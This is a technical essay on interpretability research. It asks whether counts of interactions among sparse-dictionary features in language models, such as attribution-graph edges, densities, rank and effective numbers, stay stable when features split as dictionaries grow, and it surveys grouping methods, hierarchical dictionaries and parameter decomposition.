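Suppose the encoder direction of the "say theorem" feature has an inner product of 0.7 with the general mathematics vector m and 0.2 with the algebra vector u. On algebra text, a small dictionary's "mathematics" feature along m contributes 0.7, and the error node contributes the other 0.2. A larger dictionary's "algebra" feature contributes all 0.9. The family's contribution rises from 0.7 to 0.9 because the larger dictionary reconstructs more of the activation vector, but the total input to "say theorem" stays the same.

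If the target splits instead, so that "say theorem" becomes two copies that are active together, each copy receives 2.8. Their sum is 5.6, but their average is still 2.8. The formula Ameisen and colleagues use for edges between supernodes likewise sums over the sources and takes a weighted average over the targets, with more weight on targets that receive more of their input from outside their own group.

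An attention score is the inner product of a query vector and a key vector, each of which is a sum over active features if we ignore constants and normalisation. The score is therefore a sum over all pairs of query and key features, and this total stays the same when query and key features both split by sharing. In Liu and Deng's example, the two parts have scores of αS and (1 − α)S, which still add up to S.

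The algebra is certain, but trained dictionaries meet its condition only approximately. When Leask and colleagues swapped groups of similar features between dictionaries of different sizes, most swaps raised the reconstruction error, so the larger dictionary's features did not rebuild exactly the same vector. Nobody seems to have measured how much the summed edges of matched families differ between dictionary sizes.

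### Pattern densities

A second approach is to divide the number of interactions by the number there could have been. Graph limit theory, the mathematics of how large graphs behave as they grow, has a precise way to do this. Lovász and Szegedy (2004), in *Limits of dense graph sequences*, define the density of a pattern F with k nodes in a graph G with n nodes as:

t(F, G) = (number of ways to place F in G) / nᵏ

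The homomorphism density of a graph F with k nodes in a graph G is the probability that k nodes chosen at random from G, with repeats allowed, have all the links that F requires. The links could be connections in a whole dictionary or edges on one prompt.

Suppose a graph has four nodes, three of which are all linked to one another. Each node then splits into 10 copies, and two copies are linked exactly when their parents were.

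| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 4 | 40 |
| Links | 3 | 300 |
| Triangles | 1 | 1,000 |
| Link density | 6/16 = 0.375 | 600/1,600 = 0.375 |
| Triangle density | 6/64 = 0.094 | 6,000/64,000 = 0.094 |

The link density counts each link from both ends, so it is twice the density in the 100-feature example. Copying preserves every pattern density, a property that *Sparse graph limits, entropy maximization and transitive graphs* (2015) calls "blow up invariance". This holds because each parent has 10 copies, so choosing a random copy amounts to choosing a random parent, and two copies are linked exactly when their parents are.

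The link density stays the same only if the definition allows repeats. Without them, it would fall from 0.5 (3 of 6 pairs) before the split to 0.385 (300 of 780 pairs) after it. Lovász and Szegedy prove that the densities with and without repeats differ by less than k(k − 1)/2n. For triangles, this bound is 0.06 in a graph of 50 nodes but only 0.0000003 in a dictionary of 10 million features. The choice of definition therefore matters more for pruned attribution graphs than for whole dictionaries.

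The density of joint effects also stays the same if each effect is treated as a link among three or more nodes in a hypergraph. The 50 joint effects of order three among 100 features have a density of 50 × 6/100³ = 0.0003. After a full fourfold split, the density is 3,200 × 6/400³ = 0.0003. This holds only if the split doesn't change the order of the effects.

The converse also holds. *A measure-theoretic approach to the theory of dense hypergraphs* (2008) contains a lemma that two hypergraphs agree on every pattern density exactly when a third hypergraph is an even copying of both. The full set of densities therefore determines everything about the pattern of links except the number of copies.

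When features split unevenly, each node needs a weight. Lovász and Szegedy show that the weighted count of a pattern stays the same when one node becomes two, if the two new weights add up to the old one and each new node copies the old node's links. In the earlier example, where 10 hubs split into 31 features each, the 300 connections became 22,500 and the unweighted density rose from 0.03 to 0.14. If each child has a weight of 1/31, the weighted density stays at 0.03.

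Researchers can't assign such weights without knowing which features are siblings. A feature's share of the total activation could substitute for them, because children that are active at different times divide their parent's activation between them. This substitute is imperfect because splitting can increase a family's weight. For example, the narrow "algebra" feature along m + u had an activation of 1.41 where "mathematics" had 1.

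The result does not hold under matched inheritance, which reduced the density from 0.03 to 0.0075 in the 100-feature example. Densities are also less useful for sparse graphs, in which the number of links grows more slowly than the square of the number of nodes. If every feature keeps about 1,000 connections while a dictionary grows from one million features to 10 million, the density falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. Lovász and Szegedy note that, for sparse graphs, the density of every pattern with at least one link is zero in the limit.

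Constant density doesn't prove copying either, since about 0.0055% of pairs of the random directions in 400 dimensions considered earlier passed the threshold at both dictionary sizes. Larger patterns, such as triangles, can help distinguish copying from random overlap. If links were independent and each existed with probability 0.375, the triangle density would be 0.375³ = 0.053, compared with 0.094 in the example. But links that arise from shared dimensions aren't fully independent, so the comparison needs a baseline with realistic directions.

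### Motifs in 99 attribution graphs

Systems biologists use a related method, motif analysis, to compare networks of different sizes. They count how often each possible three-node pattern occurs, then compare that count with the counts in randomly rewired networks where every node keeps its number of links. The result is a Z-score, which is how many standard deviations the count is above or below the random average.

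One analysis covered 99 public attribution graphs with between 24 and 433 nodes. Feedforward loops, in which A feeds B and both feed C, were more common than expected by chance in every graph, with an average Z-score of 25.7. But the score tended to be higher in graphs with more links, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Dividing each graph's vector of Z-scores by its norm, which keeps only the relative sizes of the scores, reduced the correlation to −0.02.

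This corrects for graph size but not necessarily for splitting. If a graph has only the link A → C and both nodes split into two copies, the new graph has four links. It also has two patterns in which both copies of A feed one copy of C, and two in which one copy of A feeds both copies of C. Neither kind of pattern existed before the split. Pattern density avoids this problem by letting the same node fill more than one position in a pattern. For two sources feeding one target, the density is 1/8 before the split, because A can serve as both sources, and 8/64 = 1/8 after it.

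The randomly rewired graphs would gain similar patterns, which might cancel part of the change. On 21 prompts, the normalised lists from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had an average cosine similarity of 0.981. But the analysis didn't vary dictionary size, so it doesn't show whether the normalised scores stay the same when features split.

### The rank of the connections

The connections between two layers form a table with a row for each source feature and a column for each target feature. The rank of this table is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. If D contains the sources' decoder directions and E the targets' encoder directions, the table is:

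V = DEᵀ

Every direction has d entries, where d is the width of the residual stream, so the table has rank at most d, even if it has millions of rows and columns. The same limit applies to any pair of layers in a cross-layer transcoder, because each source has a single summed decoder direction for that pair.

A copied feature adds a row or column that is already in the table, so it can't raise the rank. The rank can rise when the children have different roles. Suppose "mathematics" and "say theorem" both split into two:

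| Type of split | Connections from the first source child | Connections from the second | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 |
| Partly matched children | 1.41 and 0.71 | 0.71 and 1.41 | 2 |
| Fully matched children | 0.71 and 0 | 0 and 0.71 | 2 |

The single connection before the split had rank 1. Rank therefore distinguishes copies from children with distinct connections, whereas counting at a low threshold would give four connections for both the copies and the partly matched children.

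In a large dictionary, however, rank is usually uninformative. GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and the smallest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained for it has 768 features, so the rank could be 768 at every size they tried, regardless of what happened to the features. Effective rank is more informative because it gives less weight to weak dimensions. It is the formula eᴴ applied to the table's singular values, which measure the strengths of the table's independent components.

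If every feature splits into the same number of copies, all the singular values grow by the same factor and the effective rank doesn't change. Uneven splitting can change it. For example, two separate connections of equal strength have an effective rank of 2, but if the source of one splits into three copies, the singular values are in the ratio √3 to 1 and the effective rank falls to 1.93.

The rank bound can fail after a threshold removes small connections. For example, if three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, serve as both decoder and encoder directions, the connections are 1 between matching features and −0.5 between the others, and the table has rank 2. Removing every connection smaller than 0.6 in magnitude leaves only the three connections of 1, which raises the rank to 3. Researchers should therefore calculate rank before discarding small connections.

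There is some indirect evidence that quantities of this kind are more stable than individual features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that vary with the random seed can still span subspaces (sets of directions) that recur. Its GPT-2 experiments used 21 dictionaries of 16,384 features at each layer. Stable features were more common in later layers, and were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer's dictionary. Because subspaces can recur even when features don't, a quantity that depends only on the subspace should vary less between seeds. This prediction applies to seeds at a fixed dictionary size, so the rank results for splitting remain derivations.

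### Counting similar features as less than two

In ecology, a count of species goes up when biologists reclassify one species as two, although the animals are the same. The entropy-based effective number eᴴ has the same weakness. Two features with equal shares of the activation have an effective number of 2. If one splits in half, the shares become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the effective number rises to 2.83.

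Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a measure that takes similarity into account. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives its theory. Let pᵢ be the share of feature i, and let Zᵢⱼ be the similarity between features i and j, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. One version of the measure is:

zᵢ = the sum of Zᵢⱼpⱼ over all features j

D = exp(−(the sum of pᵢ log zᵢ over all features))

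zᵢ is the combined share of feature i and everything similar to it. If no two features are similar, zᵢ is pᵢ and D equals eᴴ. If the two halves of a split are identical, each has z = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same as their parent. The feature that wasn't split also has z = 0.5, so D stays at 2.

The same reasoning proves the general result. Identical children have the parent's value of z, and their shares add up to the parent's share, so their terms in the sum add up to the parent's term. D also varies continuously with similarity, so nearly identical children change it only slightly:

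| Similarity between the halves | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 |
| 0 | 2.83 |

The narrow "algebra" and "geometry" features, which point along m + u and m + v, have a cosine similarity of 0.5. On this scale, they count as more than one feature but well under two.

*Entropy and Diversity* illustrates the advantage of accounting for similarity with a community of three species, which make up 10%, 30% and 60% of it. Biologists then reclassify the most common species as two species of 30% each. A version of the measure that depends only on the most common type would double, from 1.67 to 3.33, if the two new species were treated as unrelated. If they are assigned a similarity of 0.9, it rises only to 1.75.

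The measure also applies to edges if the similarity of two edges is defined as the similarity of their sources times the similarity of their targets. Suppose two edges carry equal influence, and both the source and the target of one edge split into two copies that are active together. That edge becomes four, each with one-eighth of the total influence. The entropy-based number of edges rises from 2 to 4, while the similarity-sensitive number stays at 2.

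The effective number of features depends heavily on how researchers define similarity. The absorbed "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the direction for "starts with S", so the two would count as almost unrelated. Small accidental similarities, on the other hand, make the effective number too low. If every pair of features has a similarity of 0.01, it can't exceed 100, however many features there are.

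This limit could be severe in practice, because random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.029, which would cap the effective number near 35. Using the square of the cosine raises the cap to about 768, the number of dimensions. Setting small similarities to zero would raise it further, but would reintroduce an arbitrary threshold.

Researchers have tested the entropy-based number on trained dictionaries. In toy networks where the true amount of superposition is known, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found a correlation of 0.94 between that amount and the estimate from a sparse autoencoder. But the effect of dictionary size depended on the sparsity penalty. Nobody seems to have tried the similarity-sensitive number on dictionaries of different sizes.

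### Treating an attribution graph as a random walk

The replacement and completeness scores of an attribution graph add up influence across features, so they might survive a split. One way to find the exact condition is to treat the graph as a random walk. The walk starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each input of the current node with a probability equal to its share of that node's total input. It stops at a prompt token or an error node. Over many walks:

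- The replacement score is the proportion that end at a token.
- The average path length is the average number of steps in the walks that end at a token.
- The completeness score is the proportion of all steps that don't land on an error node.

In the earlier example, the output received 0.7 of its input from feature F and 0.3 from an error node, while F received 0.6 from a token and 0.4 from another error node. The average walk has 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 steps, and 0.42 of walks end at a token. Since a walk can land on an error node only once, the scores have a simple relationship:

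completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / (average number of steps)

This gives 1 − 0.58/1.7 = 0.66, as before. The formula also helps to explain an odd result from Ameisen and colleagues. On the "available via telephone" prompt, the cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but very different replacement scores, 0.61 and 0.37. The formula implies about 2.0 steps per walk for the cross-layer graph and 2.9 for the per-layer one. The chance of reaching an error node at each step is similar in the two graphs, but the per-layer walks are longer, so they are more likely to reach one.

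### When the walk survives a split

To compare dictionaries, we can group the children of each feature and ask whether the groups behave like the original features. A random walk is called lumpable when grouping its states produces another random walk. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, restate a theorem by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell that this happens exactly when, for every pair of groups, all the states in the first have the same total probability of stepping into the second.

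For features, this means that siblings must receive the same share of their input from each family, token and error node. They can divide their contribution to later nodes in any way. Suppose F splits into F₁ and F₂, which supply 0.5 and 0.2 of the output's input. If each receives 0.6 of its input from the token, the replacement score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42, the same as before the split. If the grouped shares all match the original graph, path length and completeness also stay the same.

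The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If F₁ receives 0.8 of its input from the token and F₂ only 0.1, the replacement score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, which is still 0.42. But the scores match only for that output. A second output that receives 0.2 from F₁ and 0.5 from F₂ would have a score of 0.21, compared with 0.42 from the unsplit F.

Children of opposite sign break the result even if their inputs are identical. Suppose the output's raw edges are 2.8 from F and 1.2 from the error node, which gives the shares 0.7 and 0.3. F then splits into children with edges of 3.8 and −1. The signed total is unchanged, but the scores use absolute values:

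| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Share from features | 2.8/4 = 0.7 | 4.8/6 = 0.8 |
| Share from the error node | 1.2/4 = 0.3 | 1.2/6 = 0.2 |
| Replacement score | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Completeness score | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Both scores improve although the dictionary explains no more of the network. Such cases are plausible. In the earlier example based on Peng and colleagues' theorem about parent and child features, suppose λ is 0.5 and both underlying activations are 1. Then "mathematics" contributes 1.05 to "say theorem" and "algebra" contributes −0.35. These contributions add up to 0.7, but their absolute values add up to 1.4.

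When siblings are in different layers, one can also feed the other, and this can raise the completeness score just by lengthening the path from token to output. Suppose F₁ has the inputs that F used to have and supplies all the input to F₂, which supplies 0.7 of the output's input. The replacement score stays at 0.42, but the path now has three steps instead of two, and completeness rises from 0.66 to 0.76.

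Trained dictionaries are unlikely to satisfy the theorem exactly. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) uses the term "approximate lumping" for a grouping that doesn't produce an exact walk. Atay and colleagues suggest measuring how far a grouping is from exact by comparing a step followed by grouping with grouping followed by a step in the smaller system. Another of their measures is how much knowing the exact state, rather than only the current group, improves a prediction of the next group. For features, this would show whether knowing which sibling the walk has reached helps predict the next group.

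If the children's input shares differ slightly from the parent's, the replacement score changes only slightly. Let δ be the largest proportion of any child's input that would have to move to different sources for its shares to match the parent's. At each step, the large and small dictionaries' walks separate with probability at most δ, so their replacement scores differ by at most δ times the average number of steps. With δ = 0.05 and an average of two steps, the difference is at most 0.1.

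Researchers have measured the scores at several dictionary sizes but haven't tested lumpability. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, both scores improved as the dictionary grew, so they weren't constant in practice. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores also increased with conversation length, across 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Comparisons of dictionary sizes therefore need to use the same prompts.

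The influence used to calculate these scores seems to reflect real effects. In a test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect of removing the first feature from the model.

When features split, the number of nodes needed to reach a given share of the influence is much less stable than the summed influence. If 10 nodes carry 10% each, it takes 8 to reach 80%. If each splits into three equal children, it takes 24 of the 30 children, although each set of three has the same total influence as its parent had. The count can also stay the same after a split. If only one of the 10 nodes splits, 8 of the other nine still reach 80%.

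### Splits in trained dictionaries are not ideal

Real splits depart from the ideal in several ways, and each affects some quantities more than others. For example, features develop gaps. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measured sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature is active on text similar to the text that normally activates it. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those of about a million. The decline remained after the study controlled for how often features were active. At the same size, dictionaries with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity.

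These gaps compound when features interact. If two features each respond to 93% of the cases they should, and their failures are independent, both respond in 86% of cases. If each responds to only 86%, both respond in 74%. For three features, the same drop in sensitivity lowers the figure from 80% to 64%. Counts of edges and joint effects could therefore miss more cases in larger dictionaries.

A gap in one feature's activity may leave the summed contribution unchanged, because another feature may supply what is missing. If absorption is splitting into mutually exclusive categories, as Dorrell argues, the general feature and its narrow relatives contribute on different inputs, so their total is correct only if the family includes all of them. For example, if the "starts with S" family left out the feature for "short", it would show no contribution on that word. Connections and their rank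 depend on directions, so gaps in activity affect them only if the directions change too.

Features with several parents cause wider problems. In the earlier example of colours and shapes, suppose the six original features are perpendicular and equally active. When the nine combinations replace them, none of the quantities that rely on copying stays the same:

| Quantity | Six separate features | Nine combinations |
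|---|---|---|
| Share of sources connected to a target that responds only to blue | 1/6 | 3/9 |
| Dimensions that the directions span | 6 | 5 |
| Entropy-based effective number | 6 | 9 |
| Similarity-sensitive effective number | 6 | 3 |

The number of dimensions falls because the combinations aren't independent, since blue square plus red circle equals blue circle plus red square. The similarity-sensitive number falls because each combination has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to four others. Lumpability doesn't apply because it requires every feature to belong to one group. The summed contribution stays the same. If "blue" contributed 1 to a target and "square" contributed 2, "blue square" contributes 3, though the two parents no longer have separate edges.

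New features, unlike split ones, describe activity that the smaller dictionary missed. They needn't change the total contribution of existing families, but they change densities. When 100 features became 200, with 67 of them novel, the 300 connections became about 533. If the novel features had no connections, the density would fall from 0.03 to 0.013 even though the other features split by copying. New features can also raise the rank, up to d, and they raise the effective number. These increases aren't errors, because the larger dictionary describes more activity.

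The graph scores increase for the same reason. If half the error node's 0.3 share of the output moves to a new feature with the same inputs as F, the replacement score rises from 0.42 to 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51. To isolate the effect of splitting, researchers would have to separate this improvement from changes caused by new signs or longer chains.

The table shows how each quantity behaves under an ideal split. In an even copying split, every feature has the same number of copies.

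| Quantity | Under an ideal split | What can break or distort it | Tests on trained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed contribution to one target | Unchanged by sharing | A different reconstruction; missing family members; adding over split targets | None across sizes; derivation only |
| Pattern densities | Unchanged by even copying, or by uneven copying with suitable weights | Matched inheritance; several parents; new features | None for this result; derivation only |
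| Normalised motif scores | May change | New patterns among copies | Compared across prompts and transcoder types, but not sizes |
| Rank between two layers | Unchanged by copying | Children with distinct directions; thresholds | None; derivation only |
| Effective rank | Unchanged by even copying | Uneven copying; new directions | None; derivation only |
| Entropy-based effective number | Rises, for example from 2 to 2.83 | Depends on the sparsity penalty | Levels off in small networks with a strong enough penalty |
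| Similarity-sensitive effective number | Unchanged if siblings count as identical | Relatives with low similarity; accidental similarities; several parents | None; derivation only |
| Path length, completeness and replacement | Unchanged if siblings have the same input shares and signs, and don't feed one another | Opposite signs; chains of siblings; smaller reconstruction error | Completeness and replacement improve with size; lumpability untested |
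| Nodes needed for 80% of influence | Can rise, for example from 8 to 24 | Depends on which nodes split | Measured at several thresholds, but not as a test of splitting |

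## Can a count be made that does not depend on dictionary size?

The total contribution of a family of features can stay the same when the features split, but researchers can use that total only if they know which features belong to the family. One approach is therefore to group features after training and count interactions between groups. Researchers have also tried training different kinds of dictionary, and counting parts of the network itself instead of features.

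### Grouping features by hand

Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes separately for each prompt. In the acronym example, the three "Digital" features form one supernode because only the initial D matters there. On a prompt about capitalisation, keeping them separate might make more sense.

Features can be grouped because they are active in similar contexts, make similar next tokens more likely, or have similar edges. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign. They tried clustering features by decoder direction and by edges in the graph, but found no automated method that gave all the groupings they needed.

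Some of these groupings rely heavily on judgment. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode combines features for "Michael", the full name and other celebrities, and features that also respond to unrelated things. One of its features is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan, so a method that grouped features by their usual meaning would probably leave that feature out.

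Once the groups exist, a formula gives the edge from supernode S to supernode T:

edge(S → T) = (sum over t in T of wₜ × (sum over s in S of A′ₜₛ)) / (sum over t in T of wₜ)

Here A′ₜₛ is the edge from feature s to feature t as a share of t's input, and wₜ is the share of t's input that comes from outside T.

Suppose T contains two features, t₁ and t₂. All of t₁'s input comes from outside T, and S supplies 0.5 of it. S supplies 0.2 of t₂'s input, and t₁ supplies 0.5. The edge is then (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.4.

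If a feature in S splits into children that divide its contribution between them, the inner sum doesn't change and the edge stays at 0.4. It also stays at 0.4 if both features in T split into two copies, because the top and bottom of the fraction both double. But if only t₁ splits into two copies, the edge becomes (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 2.5 = 0.44. The formula therefore removes most of the effect of splitting, though a target feature with more copies gets more weight.

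The main arbitrary choice is the grouping. Two researchers who draw the boundaries differently will count different numbers of edges, even with the same dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

### Clustering by attribution profile

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups features by what they do on a set of prompts. For each feature and prompt, it computes an "attribution profile", which lists each input token's contribution to the feature's activation and the feature's contribution to each likely next token.

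To compare two features on a prompt, they take the cosine similarity of the input lists, p, and of the output lists, q. They set negative values to zero and compute the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the similarity is 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6. Two features that respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions have a similarity of 0. The algorithm averages these values over the prompts on which both features appear, then divides the features into clusters.

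Clustering features by cosine similarity should work well when children always divide their parent's activity in the same proportions, because their profiles then differ only in size, which cosine similarity ignores. Children that are active on different prompts are harder to group, because the algorithm gives a similarity of 0 to any pair that never appears together. If "say during" split into four features, each active on its own three of the twelve prompts, all four would have zero similarity to one another and could end up in the same cluster only through their similarity to other features.

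The researchers choose the number of clusters, so the reason it can't grow with the dictionary has nothing to do with the network. On questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues tried 16 and 64 clusters. The silhouette score, which approaches 1 when clusters are compact and well separated, was 0.07 for 16 clusters and 0.19 for 64. Neither score suggests that the features fall into a clear number of groups.

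Arora and colleagues also treat large differences in cluster size as a fault. This could cause problems when features split unevenly. Suppose four families have 10 features each, and one of them grows to 70 when the dictionary is enlarged. Four equal clusters would have 25 features each, so they would have to divide the large family and merge the small ones. The algorithm doesn't force clusters to be equal, but scoring it on how similar they are in size favours clusterings of this kind.

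### Grouping by responses to test prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by fixed rules instead of choosing the number of groups. They start with a prompt such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model writes four or five similar prompts about the concepts involved, and the researchers record where each feature is most active. A feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" joins the "Texas" group. One that peaks on words such as "is" just before "Austin" joins the "Say (Austin)" group.

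For the Dallas prompt, this procedure placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups. The replacement score for these features was 0.53. A human annotation of the same prompt placed 21 features in five groups and had a replacement score of 0.30.

Birardi and Paulo then tested whether the groups affect the model's answers. They suppressed the groups for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Random features from the same layers succeeded in 0.7% of cases, and features chosen only for their influence in 4.2%. The test was lenient, since it took the best result for each pair over several combinations of groups and a range of strengths, but they also searched over strengths for the controls. On a task about painters' first names, the method succeeded for only 18.9% of pairs.

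The number of groups should depend less on dictionary size here than the number of features does, because the groups are named after concepts in the prompts. If a "Texas" feature split into five children that all peaked on "Texas", they would still form one group. But the rules use thresholds for properties such as how consistently a feature peaks on the same word. A child active on only one of the five test prompts could fail a threshold that its parent passed, and so change groups or drop out.

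### Asking a language model to group features

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from examples of text that activate it. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches, and merges or removes groups. The table gives averages for 15 graphs that people also annotated.

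| Features considered | Features grouped | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Top 100 | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Top 200 | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| All features in the pruned graph | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Human annotation | 33.7 | 6.6 |

The number of grouped features rose almost eightfold, but the number of groups hardly changed. This is encouraging, since a stable count needs extra features to join existing groups. However, the extra features in this test were less influential ones from the same dictionary, not features produced by splitting others. The model was also told that later features rarely add new concepts and that new groups should be rare, which favored this result. Without the final merging step, the average was 11.1 groups instead of 8.3.

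Patel and colleagues also applied the method to individual neurons. Over 100 graphs about capital cities, it grouped 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of neurons, which they take as a sign that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. The average number of grouped nodes was similar, at 27 transcoder features and 32 neurons, but the graphs had about 45 transcoder features on average and 148 neurons. Part of the gap in percentages probably comes from this difference in graph size. In the 15 annotated graphs, the method grouped 54% of the top 50 transcoder features but 45% of the top 150. With graphs of equal size, the gap might therefore be closer to twofold than threefold.

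Groups can also make sense without showing how the model works. In a check on 20 graphs from a set of about 200 addition problems, a language model given a group's description picked out the member feature from ten candidates 87% of the time. But across the full set, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism, and most were named after digits or symbols in the prompt. A count of interactions between such groups might be stable and still not reflect how the model adds.

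### Would two dictionaries give the same groups?

The published tests of these three methods don't settle whether a count can be made that does not depend on dictionary size. Arora and colleagues group neurons, which have no dictionary size. The other two tests, by Birardi and Paulo and by Patel and colleagues, each use one set of transcoders.

To find out, researchers could build graphs for the same prompts from a small and a large dictionary and run the same grouping method on both. They could then match groups by the tokens on which they are active and compare the edges between matched groups. Counting the groups wouldn't be enough, because both graphs could have eight groups with different contents. Researchers could also check the groups for lumpability, since the features in a good group should all receive the same share of their input from any given other group. Running the method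 twice on the same dictionary would show how much disagreement comes from the method itself.

Birardi and Paulo's swapping experiment could also apply here, because it works with any grouping. If the "Texas" groups from two dictionaries represent the same part of the model's computation, suppressing either should change the output in about the same way. Similar effects would be stronger evidence than matching names, which a language model might choose mostly from the prompt.

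### Dictionaries with several levels

Ordinary sparse dictionaries don't arrange features in levels, so a larger one can lose a general feature when it gains specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues suggest researchers probably need hierarchical dictionaries and mention Matryoshka sparse autoencoders and meta-SAEs as possible remedies.

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, each of which contains the one before. The training loss adds up the error at every level:

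loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + any sparsity penalty

The reconstruction x̂₁ uses only the features of the smallest dictionary, x̂₂ uses those of the next, and so on. The smallest dictionary therefore has to reconstruct the input without the larger ones. If its "mathematics" feature were inactive on algebra, it would reconstruct algebra badly, even if a larger dictionary had an "algebra" feature that compensated. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reported less absorption than in ordinary dictionaries, but slightly worse reconstruction.

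This can prevent one connection from becoming several, because "mathematics" can keep the direction m and remain the only feature connected to a target that reads m.

But the small dictionary may not learn m. Suppose it has room for one feature, and algebra text (m + u) and geometry text (m + v) are equally common. The best single feature reconstructs both as m + u/2 + v/2. The larger dictionary then has to add the difference, which is (u − v)/2 on algebra text and (v − u)/2 on geometry text.

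A target that reads only v receives no input from the network on algebra text, because m + u contains no v. In the dictionary, however, "mathematics" contributes 0.5 to the target and "algebra" contributes −0.5. These sum to the correct total of zero, but the graph has two edges that cancel, where an ideal description has none. A hierarchical dictionary can therefore avoid some extra interactions and create others.

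The researcher also has to choose the size of each level and which level to count. One useful test would be to keep the inner sizes fixed, enlarge only the outermost dictionary, and check whether the connections among the inner features change. They could, because all the levels train together.

### Choosing the size by description length

Another option is to keep an ordinary dictionary and use a rule to choose its size. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of a network's activations at a given accuracy. They argued that rewarding only sparsity and accuracy favours dictionaries that are far too large.

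In a simple version of the calculation, each active feature takes more bits to describe when the dictionary is larger. Suppose it takes log₂ n bits to identify which of n features is active, and 8 more bits to give its activation. With 16,384 features and 50 active on a token, the description takes 50 × (14 + 8) = 1,100 bits. With 131,072 features, each active feature takes 17 + 8 = 25 bits, so the larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if it needs fewer than 44 active features for the same accuracy. Splitting every feature into four alternatives without reducing L0 would add 2 bits per active feature with no benefit.

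Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. The shortest descriptions used features for substantial line segments rather than small fragments or whole memorised digits. An intermediate level of detail can therefore be best, at least for simple images.

This rule would pick one dictionary size and so give one interaction count. But that size would still depend on the accuracy required, how precisely the description records each activation, and whether the description includes the dictionary. A dictionary of 131,072 features with 768 numbers each takes about 1.6 billion bits to store at 16 bits per number. This adds about 1.6 bits per token over a billion tokens, but about 1,600 over a million. If the dictionary is included, the best size would therefore also depend on how much text the researcher wants to describe.

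Activations that have a short description may also interact in ways that take a long description. Bushnaq and colleagues, who use description length to study parameters, raise the same problem. They say that describing the parameters used on an input is only a proxy for describing the computation, and that finding a general measure of computational simplicity is an open problem.

### Training for few connections

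Researchers can also train directly for sparse interactions between dictionary features, and Ameisen and colleagues mention existing methods for doing so. For a transcoder, the simplest approach would be to add a training penalty proportional to the total size of its connections.

The mathematics example shows how this could discourage splitting. When narrow features along m + u and m + v replace separate features along m, u and v, the total connection to "say theorem" rises from 0.7 to about 0.99, but the total activation on algebra text falls from 2 to 1.41.

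If λ is the weight of the connection penalty and μ the weight of the activity penalty, the narrow features increase the connection penalty by 0.29λ and reduce the activity penalty by 0.59μ. Training therefore favours splitting when λ is less than about twice μ, and favours the general feature when λ is greater. The number of connections still depends on chosen settings, λ and μ, though not directly on dictionary size.

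A stronger penalty will usually produce fewer connections, whatever the network's structure. The lower count is useful only if the transcoder still describes the network's mechanisms accurately. A graph can be simpler because it skips steps that the network may take, as when the cross-layer transcoder left out a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features. Researchers would need to check the remaining connections, and a sample of the missing ones, by intervening on the original network.

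### Dividing up the network's parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues take a different approach by dividing the network's weights instead of its activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are learned directions. Each subcomponent measures how much of the activation vector lies along vᵢ and writes that amount along uᵢ. An extra term holds any part of W that the subcomponents miss. A second network estimates the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each token, from 0 for unnecessary to 1 for necessary. During training, each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask:

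mask = g + (1 − g) × r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1

A necessary subcomponent always has a mask of 1, while an unnecessary one can have any mask from 0 to 1. Training keeps the importance values low but requires the output to stay nearly the same for every combination of r. Testing every combination is impossible, so training uses random values of r and values that an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible.

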